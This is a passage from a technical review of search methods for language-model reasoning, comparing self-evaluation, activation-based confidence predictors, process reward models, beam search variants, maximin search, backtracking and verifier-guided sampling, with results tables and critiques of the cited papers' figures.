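Xie and colleagues give an example of how a stronger judge, GPT-4, can help. In the problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. A program written by Codex added the 2 pounds instead of subtracting them. Codex scored the faulty line higher than GPT-4 did, and scored the next line, which correctly added the two weights, lower. GPT-4 was not fully reliable either, since its three ratings of the faulty line varied widely.

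### A confidence predictor trained on internal activations

Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, argue that self-evaluation is overconfident and replace it with a trained predictor. They tested a score closely related to Xie's, the probability that a model answers "true" when asked whether an answer is right. For Llama 2 13B on four question-answering datasets, the average gap between this probability and the actual share of correct answers ranged from 13 to 48 percentage points, compared with 2 to 4 for their predictor.

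Overconfidence alone would not change a ranking by C, because scores that are all too high can still be in the right order. But in a weighted sum, it reduces the scorer's influence. If a model rates a bad step 0.90 and a good one 0.99, their logarithms differ by 0.095. If it rated them 0.3 and 0.8, the difference would be 0.98, about ten times as large. A larger λ could make up for that, but no positive weight can correct a scorer that orders the candidates badly. On two of the datasets, the AUC of self-evaluation was 0.51 and 0.42, where 0.5 is chance. The predictor's AUC was between 0.89 and 0.94 on all four.

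The predictor uses the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally while reading a text. Chen and colleagues built it as follows:

1. Collect correct reasoning steps and have GPT-4o rewrite them to contain errors.
2. Run the correct and incorrect steps through the model and record the activations of each attention head, a component that combines information from different tokens.
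3. Train a small classifier on each head to tell correct steps from incorrect ones, and select the heads that do this best.
4. Train one linear classifier on the selected heads' activations at the last token of a step. Its output is the confidence β, between 0 and 1.

The best single heads classified steps with up to 85% accuracy. The predictor takes very little computation, but unlike self-evaluation it needs labelled steps and access to the model's activations. It was also trained on deliberate errors written by GPT-4o, which may differ from the generator's own errors.

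During the search, the model proposes three next steps and keeps the one with the highest value of

0.5 β + 0.5 P̄

where P̄ is the geometric mean of the step's token probabilities. Like the entailment search of Sridhar and Visser, this averages probabilities instead of adding logarithms.

The table shows average accuracy over five text datasets for the first four models and four image datasets for the last three.

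| Generator | One chain | Majority vote | Self-evaluation search | Activation predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6 | 52.7 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 57.2 | 57.2 | 56.6 | 58.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.2 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 75.3 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| LLaVA 7B | 34.9 | 32.9 | 38.0 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA 13B | 36.4 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.2 | 65.4 | 64.1 | 65.6 |

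The predictor had the best average for every model, but never by more than 2 points, and on some datasets it scored lower than another method. With the distilled DeepSeek model, for example, it scored 84.0% on GSM8K, compared with 85.3% for a single chain and 82.3% for self-evaluation search. Chen and colleagues suggest that models trained for long reasoning already write in coherent patterns and that the search disturbs them.

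The comparison is also less favorable to self-evaluation than the original experiments were. It allowed three candidates per step instead of 80, and only three chains for the majority vote. In the text experiments, self-evaluation chose among sampled steps while the predictor chose among steps found by beam search, so the two scorers had different candidates. In the image experiments, both used beam search, and the predictor's advantage was 1.5 to 2.0 points.

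Chen and colleagues also picked at random among the three candidates, which cut the accuracy of Llama 2 13B on SVAMP from 55.7% to 51.6%. Random choice removes both β and P̄, so this result doesn't show how much the predictor adds to the likelihood. *ReProbe* (2025) describes a wider search that uses a different scorer, also based on internal states. The search keeps five chains, samples five continuations of each, and ranks the continuations by the step score alone.

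### Internal confidence compared with a separate verifier

*Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's own confidence with the judgement of a separate verifier, using three open models that answer questions about images. It measures confidence by the log-likelihood of the generated text and uses Gemini 2 as the verifier. The table gives accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions.

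| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Mulberry | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 38.1 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Beam search by internal confidence | 39.1 | 34.0 | 41.7 |
| Best-of-n by internal confidence | 42.4 | 35.7 | 41.9 |
| Best-of-n by separate verifier | 47.1 | 37.1 | 43.3 |
| Majority vote | 45.2 | 40.5 | 42.9 |

For all three models, the separate verifier chose more accurate answers than internal confidence did, by 1.4 to 4.7 points. Only Qwen2.5-VL benefited from best-of-n, since for the other two models a single chain was more accurate than the answers either scorer chose.

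The separate verifier may have had an advantage because Gemini was a better judge, rather than because it was independent. Without any of these methods, Gemini answered 61.0% of the questions correctly, while the three open models answered between 28.6% and 39.5%. Ahmadpour and colleagues warn that a model may overrate its own answers, but likelihood is a different signal from a prompted judgement. A direct test of shared errors would compare a model's self-evaluation with evaluation by a different model of equal ability, using the same candidates for both.

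## Beam search with a process reward model

A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model trained to rate each step of an unfinished solution. In most searches that use one, the PRM's scores alone determine which partial solutions are kept, and the generator's likelihood affects only which steps the generator proposes. Small searches of this kind do better than sampling a single solution, but larger ones have often done no better than sampling complete solutions independently, and sometimes much worse.

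### How the search works

Beam search with a PRM usually follows the same cycle as the self-evaluation search of Xie and colleagues, but uses the PRM's score instead of their combined score. In each round, it keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial solutions and samples several next steps for each.

Ranking by the PRM alone is equivalent to setting λ to infinity in the general rule. As in weak-to-strong search, sampling from the generator keeps improbable steps rare, but they appear more often as the search widens. A step that the generator produces 1% of the time appears in about 8% of sets of eight continuations and 47% of sets of 64.

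A verifier for partial solutions is either a PRM in the narrow sense, which estimates whether the latest step is correct, or a *value model*, which estimates the chance that the partial solution will lead to a correct answer. A PRM in this sense learns from steps labelled by people or an automatic procedure. A correct step can still be useless. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem about a sequence in which each term is one more than twice the previous term. Solving it takes an argument about prime numbers, but a search guided by step correctness kept listing terms up to the 21st. The steps shown scored 0.999 or 1.000, though none brought the solution closer.

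*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) points out that the scores must also allow comparisons both between continuations of the same partial solution and between entirely different solutions. A PRM that scores only the latest step may handle the first comparison well but fail at the second, because a sound step can follow an earlier mistake. Many systems therefore combine the scores of all the steps so far by multiplying them, averaging them or taking the lowest.

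*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes lookahead search, a variant that continues each candidate for at most k more steps before scoring it. The summarisation searches are similar, but they complete each partial text before scoring it.

### Gains over a single solution

Dalal and colleagues found no benefit from searching by perplexity but clear gains from searching with a PRM. The PRM search kept four partial solutions and sampled four continuations of each. Compared with sampling a single solution, it raised average accuracy over ten subjects from 42.3% to 51.2% for Mistral, from 59.2% to 65.4% for Llama and from 71.7% to 75.1% for Qwen.

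A single solution is a weak baseline for a search that generates 16 candidates at every step, because best-of-n with the same PRM might have gained as much. Dalal and colleagues did not test beams wider than four because one run with a beam width of four took about a week on one graphics card for a single subject.

The gains also depend on how the PRM is trained. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several training methods, using the same small generator, a beam of four and up to 12 continuations of each partial solution. With the larger of two PRM sizes and 12 continuations, the paper's own method beat a value model trained only on final answers by 4.9% on two mathematics benchmarks. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels did much worse, and its accuracy varied more with the number of continuations.

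### When repeated sampling overtakes search

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares verifier-guided search to repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently. The generators are Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, tested on the school problems of GSM8K and the competition problems of MATH. The verifiers are a PRM and a value model trained on final answers. The paper reports *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one returned solution is correct, which is the oracle score of the returned set.

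PRM-guided search on GSM8K had over 20% higher coverage than repeated sampling when one solution was returned. Its coverage was lower than repeated sampling's at 16 solutions, and it trailed by about 5% at 32. On MATH, search with the value model fell behind at only four solutions and trailed by about 20% at 32. The table shows the difference in coverage between search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath on MATH, by difficulty level.

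| Verifier | Solutions returned | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6% | +23.0% | +21.3% | +17.7% | +7.0% |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1% | −6.0% | −15.6% | −19.3% | −23.9% |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5% | +18.9% | +12.1% | +13.5% | +2.5% |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6% | −24.4% | −42.5% | −43.8% | −37.8% |

Search lost most on the harder problems, where developers most want it to help. The value model also did worse on difficulty levels missing from its training data. At 32 solutions, its deficit on level 5 grew from 23.9% to 32.8% when the training set had no level 5 problems.

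The comparison gave both methods the same number of finished solutions, but search generated far more text because it sampled eight continuations for each partial solution it kept. It would have looked even worse with computation matched. However, varied solutions improve coverage, and solutions from a beam often share their early steps, so one early mistake can spoil all 32. Independent samples don't share this risk. A system that must return a single answer cannot use all of that variety, so the gap in final accuracy could be smaller.

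To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. They checked whether each failed search had run out of valid candidates or had discarded them. With the value model as verifier, a beam size of 8 and 64 candidates, 77% to 89% of the failures came from discarding valid candidates. In a separate test of only the first round, they raised the number of candidates to 256. More problems then had a valid candidate, but the verifiers kept a valid one barely more often, and sometimes less often.

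One remedy Yu and colleagues tried was to draw the surviving candidates at random with probabilities based on exp(score/τ), as Xie and colleagues did. On MATH, this improved selection accuracy by 2.8% at τ = 0.1 and 6.1% at τ = 10. The value model was trained on labels of 0 and 1, so its scores should lie mostly between 0 and 1. At τ = 10, the best candidate is then only about 10% more likely than the worst to be picked in the first draw. An almost random choice therefore kept a valid candidate more often than the verifier's ranking did. Yu and colleagues did not report whether it also solved more problems.

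### Search compared with best-of-n

The results for final accuracy are less dramatic. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and its matching PRM on 23 sets of problems.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4% |
| Best of 8, ranked by the PRM's last score | 72.7% |
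| Search keeping 1 partial solution, 6 continuations | 71.6% |
| Search keeping 1 partial solution, 20 continuations | 71.2% |
| Beam search keeping 4 partial solutions | 71.9% |
| Oracle over 8 solutions | 79.8% |

The difference between beam search and best-of-8 was not statistically significant, but beam search generated many more tokens. Raising the number of continuations from 6 to 20 didn't help either. The oracle score shows that the generator often produced a correct solution that the PRM failed to rank first.

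How best-of-8 combined the step scores mattered little as long as bad steps could lower the overall score. Using the last score, the average, the lowest score or the product gave between 72.0% and 72.7%. Adding the scores gave 67.6%, probably because every extra step raises the total. Taking the highest score gave 68.8%, because one good step is then enough for a high overall score, however many bad steps there are.

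Cinquin and colleagues attribute the weak results of search to unreliable early scores. The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some decline is unavoidable, because even a perfect estimate of the chance of success correlates less with the outcome when more steps remain that could go right or wrong. Early pruning is therefore risky, but the decline doesn't establish how much better a PRM could do. Correlations were also lower on problem sets unlike the PRM's training data. The study covers only one generator and one PRM.

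If early scores are the least informative, a search can delay its decisions. *PRM-BAS* (2025), which applies PRMs to questions about images, starts with a wide beam and narrows it:

beam width at step t = max(b₀ − kt, ε)

The starting width is b₀, k is the number of places removed at each step, and ε is the minimum width. With b₀ = 10, k = 2 and ε = 2, the widths are 10, 8, 6, 4 and then 2. The search keeps more alternatives in the early steps and saves computation in the later ones.

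### A bound on keeping a wrong prefix

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse how noisy scores misdirect a search. A *prefix* is a partial solution, and it is *viable* if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. Joo and Klabjan assume that the PRM's score is the prefix's true value plus a bounded bias and independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

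A search that keeps one prefix goes wrong when a non-viable prefix scores higher than every viable one. Joo and Klabjan look at one way this can happen: the noise of every viable prefix stays below some cutoff, while at least one non-viable prefix has enough noise to clear the cutoff and make up its deficit in value. If a pool contains N₊ viable and N₋ non-viable prefixes, this gives

P(the search keeps a non-viable prefix) ≥ Φ(a)^N₊ × [1 − Φ(a + γ)^N₋]

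where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and a is the cutoff in units of σ. The *normalised gap* γ is the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any non-viable one before noise, also in units of σ. The inequality holds for every a, so the best bound comes from the a that makes the right-hand side largest.

Suppose γ = 1 and the pool has 2 viable and 14 non-viable prefixes. The best cutoff is about 0.45, and the bound is 0.454 × 0.657 ≈ 0.30. With four times as many of each, 8 viable and 56 non-viable, the best cutoff is about 1.2 and the bound is 0.376 × 0.543 ≈ 0.20.

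The lower bound is smaller for the larger pool, so it can't by itself show that wider pools hurt. It also doesn't prove that errors become rarer, but in the simplest case they do. If every viable prefix leads every non-viable one by σ, the exact probability of keeping a non-viable prefix falls from 0.56 with the smaller pool to 0.43 with the larger one. A larger pool is also more likely to contain a viable prefix. If each candidate has a one-in-eight chance of being viable, the probability that none is viable is about 12% with 16 candidates and 0.02% with 64.

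Widening hurts in this model if nearly all the extra candidates are non-viable. With 2 viable and 62 non-viable prefixes, the bound rises to about 0.56. Dalal and colleagues assume a case like this in their formula for when search stops helping, which allows only one correct candidate. But sampling more continuations from the same generator normally adds viable prefixes too, so independent noise is a poor explanation for why more candidates sometimes made selection worse in Yu and colleagues' results. Errors shared by many similar candidates are a more likely cause.

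Keeping more prefixes gives some protection, because the search then fails only if non-viable prefixes fill the entire beam. For the pool of 2 viable and 14 non-viable prefixes, keeping four instead of one lowers the bound from 0.30 to about 0.07.

Small risks still add up over a long solution. If the search has a 5% chance of losing its last viable prefix at each step, it keeps one through ten steps with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so it fails about 40% of the time. Over 20 steps, it fails about 64% of the time.

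This calculation assumes that a search can never recover from a non-viable prefix, which is true by definition. But the definition is hard to apply to language models, because a model can write a wrong step and then correct it. Strictly, almost any prefix has some continuation that reaches the right answer. The 40% figure fits generators that rarely correct themselves better than models trained to check their work.

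### A penalty on keeping similar prefixes

Joo and Klabjan's remedy addresses shared errors. If a PRM overrates one line of reasoning, it probably overrates close variants of it too, and a beam that keeps the highest scores may fill up with those variants. *Maximin search* therefore chooses the set of prefixes that maximises

sum of the PRM scores − B √(sum of Kᵢⱼ over all pairs i, j in the set)

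Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between prefixes i and j, from 0 to 1, computed from the PRM's internal representation of each. The sum counts each pair in both orders and includes each prefix's similarity to itself, which is 1. B sets the strength of the penalty.

The square root comes from a worst-case calculation. Joo and Klabjan assume that the PRM's errors vary smoothly, so similar prefixes have similar errors, and that B limits the size of those errors. The penalty is the largest total error that the chosen set could have. It is 2B for two identical prefixes, because their errors are the same and add up, and 1.41B for two prefixes with a similarity of 0. Subtracting the penalty gives the lowest true value that the set could have, and the search picks the set with the highest minimum.

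Suppose the search must keep two of three prefixes. A scores 0.90, B scores 0.88 and C scores 0.80. A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to C. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the possible pairs compare as follows.

| Set | Sum of scores | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.78 | 0.5 × √3.8 = 0.97 | 0.81 |
| A and C | 1.70 | 0.5 × √2.4 = 0.77 | **0.93** |
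| B and C | 1.68 | 0.5 × √2.4 = 0.77 | 0.91 |

Ordinary beam search would keep A and B. Maximin search keeps A and C whenever the penalty strength is above about 0.20.

Checking every set is impractical for larger beams, since there are about 5 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16 prefixes from 64, so the method builds a set one prefix at a time and then swaps prefixes as long as swapping improves the result. This added about 0.27% to the running time with 16 candidates. The system sets the penalty strength separately for each pool, based on how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution.

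Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small generators and a PRM of 1.5 billion parameters. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy with 16 candidates, then with 64. The PRM search keeps a quarter of the candidates at each step.

| Generator and benchmark | Beam search by likelihood | Best-of-n | PRM search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 72.2 / 75.2 | 75.2 / 76.8 | 72.4 / 76.6 | 76.8 / 78.8 |
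| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 8.9 / 15.6 | 16.7 / 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 15.6 / 17.8 | 13.3 / 17.8 | 15.6 / 17.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 53.6 / 53.0 | 63.4 / 65.8 | 63.2 / 66.4 | 63.8 / 70.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AIME 2024 | 3.3 / 3.3 | 6.7 / 5.6 | 4.4 / 7.8 | 8.9 / 8.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AIME 2025 | 6.7 / 0.0 | 2.2 / 3.3 | 2.2 / 6.7 | 2.2 / 7.8 |

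The MATH-500 results are the most informative because that benchmark has 500 problems. On it, maximin search beat ordinary PRM search by 0.6 to 4.4 points and best-of-n by 0.4 to 4.4 points. With Qwen on the AIME exams, maximin search only matched best-of-n.

The abstract reports an average improvement of 17% to 35% over PRM search. These are relative gains, and the AIME papers have a large effect on them. Each AIME paper has 30 problems, so the rise from 8.9% to 16.7% is about 2.3 more correct answers, averaged over three runs, but a relative gain of 88%. The printed results don't reproduce the abstract's range. Averaged over the two AIME papers, MATH-500 and GSM8K, the relative gains for the four combinations of generator and pool size are about 3%, 9%, 26% and 28%. The text also reports that Phi rose from 6.7% to 13.3% on AIME 2024 with 64 candidates, but the results table lists 7.8% and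 8.9%.

Joo and Klabjan also added noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. At a standard deviation of 1, the accuracy of PRM search fell by 12.7% in relative terms, while the accuracy of maximin search changed by 1.4%. The paper gives two noise-free accuracies for PRM search, 76% and 71%. The reported decline fits 71%, since losing 9 of 71 correct answers is a fall of 12.7%, and no whole number out of 76 gives that figure. The same reasoning suggests that maximin search started from 74%, not the stated 79%. Maximin search was more robust to noise whichever baselines are correct, though the sample is small.

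The main comparison doesn't include diverse beam search or the random selection that Yu and colleagues tried. Either might also stop a beam from filling up with variants of one mistake, so the results don't show how much of the gain depends on this particular penalty.

### Backtracking

Another response to unreliable scores is to let the search undo a step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* presents an algorithm called VGB that treats generation as a random walk on a tree of partial answers. From any partial answer, the walk can move forward to a continuation or back to the version before the last step. The chance of each move is proportional to the following weights:

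- forward to a continuation: the generator's probability for that step × the verifier's value for the result
- back: the verifier's value for the current partial answer

Suppose the verifier gives the current partial answer a value of 0.6. It has two possible continuations, one with probability 0.6 and value 0.1, and the other with probability 0.4 and value 0.3. The forward weights are 0.06 and 0.12, and the backward weight is 0.6, so the walk goes back 77% of the time. The continuations are worth only 0.18 on average, which suggests that the verifier overrated the current text. If its value had also been 0.18, the walk would have gone back half the time. (In the version that the paper analyses, the walk also stays where it is on half of all turns.)

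The walk visits an overrated partial answer more often but also leaves it more often. These effects cancel in the long run, so finished answers appear in proportion to the generator's probability times their final score. When that score is exp(r/β), this is the distribution q\* that balances reward against divergence from the generator. If the final scores are exact, errors in the intermediate scores affect how long the walk takes to reach these proportions but not the proportions themselves.

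Without backtracking, even small errors can build up. In one of the paper's examples, a generator writes the letters a, b and c at random, and a valid answer contains no c. A perfect verifier would lead to equal numbers of a and b. If the verifier overrates any text ending in a by 10%, a method that samples each letter in proportion to probability times value picks a 52.4% of the time. An answer of 400 letters will then contain about 210 a's on average instead of 200, a shift of about one standard deviation.

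In a second example, the verifier's scores arrive one step late. The scores are the same for every possible next step, so they can't help choose one, but they do show whether the previous step was a mistake. Only a method that can backtrack can use that information.

The guarantee assumes that every intermediate value is within a fixed factor of its true value. The number of moves then grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. The total grows with the cube because the walk may stop at an unfinished answer and need a restart, though the paper notes a modification that reduces the total to the square. Exact final scores are available when a program can check the answer, but not when a mathematics system relies on a learned verifier. The paper proves a weaker guarantee for systems without exact final scores.

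The experiments cover bracket sequences, small artificial tasks and test cases for a Python function, but no mathematics benchmarks. On the Python task, VGB's outputs matched the intended length distribution better than those of the step-by-step method (an error of 69.8 versus 92.2). The share of distinct outputs was nearly the same, at 37.4% and 37.0%. These results support the claim about distributions more than any claim about solving harder problems.

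### Sampling with the verifier's guidance

Fadeeva and colleagues also sample instead of always keeping the highest scores. Their method, verifier-guided self-consistency (VGSC), aims to draw solutions in proportion to

p(y|x) × V(y)^α

where V(y) is the product of the PRM's scores for all the steps. The logarithm is log p(y|x) + α log V(y), the general rule with λ = α. Beam search looks for the solution that maximises a score, whereas VGSC draws several solutions at random and takes a majority vote on their answers.

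The method builds each solution as follows:

1. Sample a next step from the generator.
2. Compute V, the PRM's probability that the step is correct, and Q, a second model's estimate of the chance that the solution will reach the right answer from there.
3. Accept the step with probability (VQ)^α. Otherwise sample another, up to five in total.
4. If the method rejects all five, choose one of them at random, with a weight of w/(1 − w), where w is its acceptance probability.
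5. Repeat until the solution is complete.

As in soft best-of-n, the acceptance rule leaves out the generator's likelihood because sampling already accounts for it. A larger exponent α makes the method more selective. A step with VQ = 0.93 is about 1.3 times as likely to be accepted as one with VQ = 0.72 when α = 1, and about 13 times as likely when α = 10.

The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator with a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on mathematics. Beam search and VGSC both used five chains and five candidates per step.

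| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Knights & Knaves (logic) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| Majority vote, 25 solutions | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Vote weighted by the PRM, 25 solutions | 80.5 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 |
| Beam search by V | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 46.0 |
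| Beam search by Q | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| Beam search by Q, then vote | 79.0 | 43.8 | 66.6 | 49.5 | 64.5 | 60.7 |
| VGSC, α = 1 | 80.1 | 43.3 | 66.5 | 51.1 | 56.5 | 59.5 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 81.1 | 45.0 | 70.3 | 54.5 | 64.5 | 63.1 |

Beam search guided by step-correctness scores did worse than a single solution on all three benchmarks outside mathematics. The PRM had no training on those subjects, and a search that always keeps the highest-scoring candidates can end up favoring those that the PRM wrongly scores highly. On random subsets of 100 questions, beam search also got worse as the search grew on ScienceQA and OlympiadBench, but stayed competitive on MATH, which resembles the PRM's training data.

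VGSC beat the weighted vote by only 0.6 points on MATH, but by more on ScienceQA and CommonsenseQA. At α = 10, VGSC used somewhat more computation than the weighted vote and about 6.5 times as much as the plain majority vote. Using the lowest step score instead of the product of step scores raised the weighted vote's average to 61.1%, which narrows VGSC's lead.

The evidence on the best value of α is mixed. Average accuracy was 59.5% at α = 1, 61.9% at 5, 63.1% at 10 and 62.5% at 20, and the main text recommends values from 10 to 20. In the appendix, which uses smaller subsets, the best results were at around 3 to 5. At α = 10, the method rejected all five proposals in about two-thirds of steps, so most steps came from the fallback rule. The proof that VGSC samples from nearly the right distribution is most useful when the fallback is rare.

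Fadeeva and colleagues attribute part of the gain to using both V and Q. In VGSC at α = 10, using both gave 63.1%, compared with 62.4% for Q alone and 61.8% for V alone. In plain beam search, ranking by their product gave 53.6%, which was better than V alone (46.0%) but worse than Q alone (58.7%). When the search ended with a majority vote, the product (60.8%) did about as well as Q alone (60.7%) and better than V alone (57.0%).

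Sampling doesn't help when the verifier is wrong about the task. One question was whether the word "pink" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". The correct answer is yes, because "pink" falls between them alphabetically. A plain vote over the generator's solutions got this right, but the PRM gave higher scores to solutions that relied on the meaning of the guide words, and both the weighted vote and VGSC answered no.

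### Putting likelihood back into the score

None of these beam search experiments compares ranking the same candidates by the PRM alone with ranking them by the PRM plus a weighted log-likelihood. The nearest comparison is the self-evaluation search of Xie and colleagues, where adding the generator's probability back to the score raised accuracy from 74.5% to 80.2%. Their scorer was the generator, prompted to evaluate its own steps, so search with a trained PRM might benefit less.

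Results conflict on how well likelihood alone guides beam search. Dalal and colleagues found that perplexity was useless or harmful as a guide for three models. Joo and Klabjan found that with Qwen, beam search by likelihood did nearly as well as PRM search on MATH-500 and better on AIME 2024, but with Phi it did much worse on MATH-500. How much adding log p helps probably depends on the generator, so a weight tuned for one could be wrong for another.

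VGSC's results at different values of α don't settle the question, because changing α also changes how often the method falls back on its second rule. A clean test would save the candidates from each round of a PRM search, rank them with several values of λ, and sample several completions from each candidate kept to see whether it can still lead to the right answer. It would also need to run a full search with each λ, since the candidates in later rounds depend on which ones the search kept earlier. As with best-of-n, adding log p to the scores of sampled candidates counts the generator's preferences twice, though it could still help if the PRM mainly overrates steps that the generator rarely writes.
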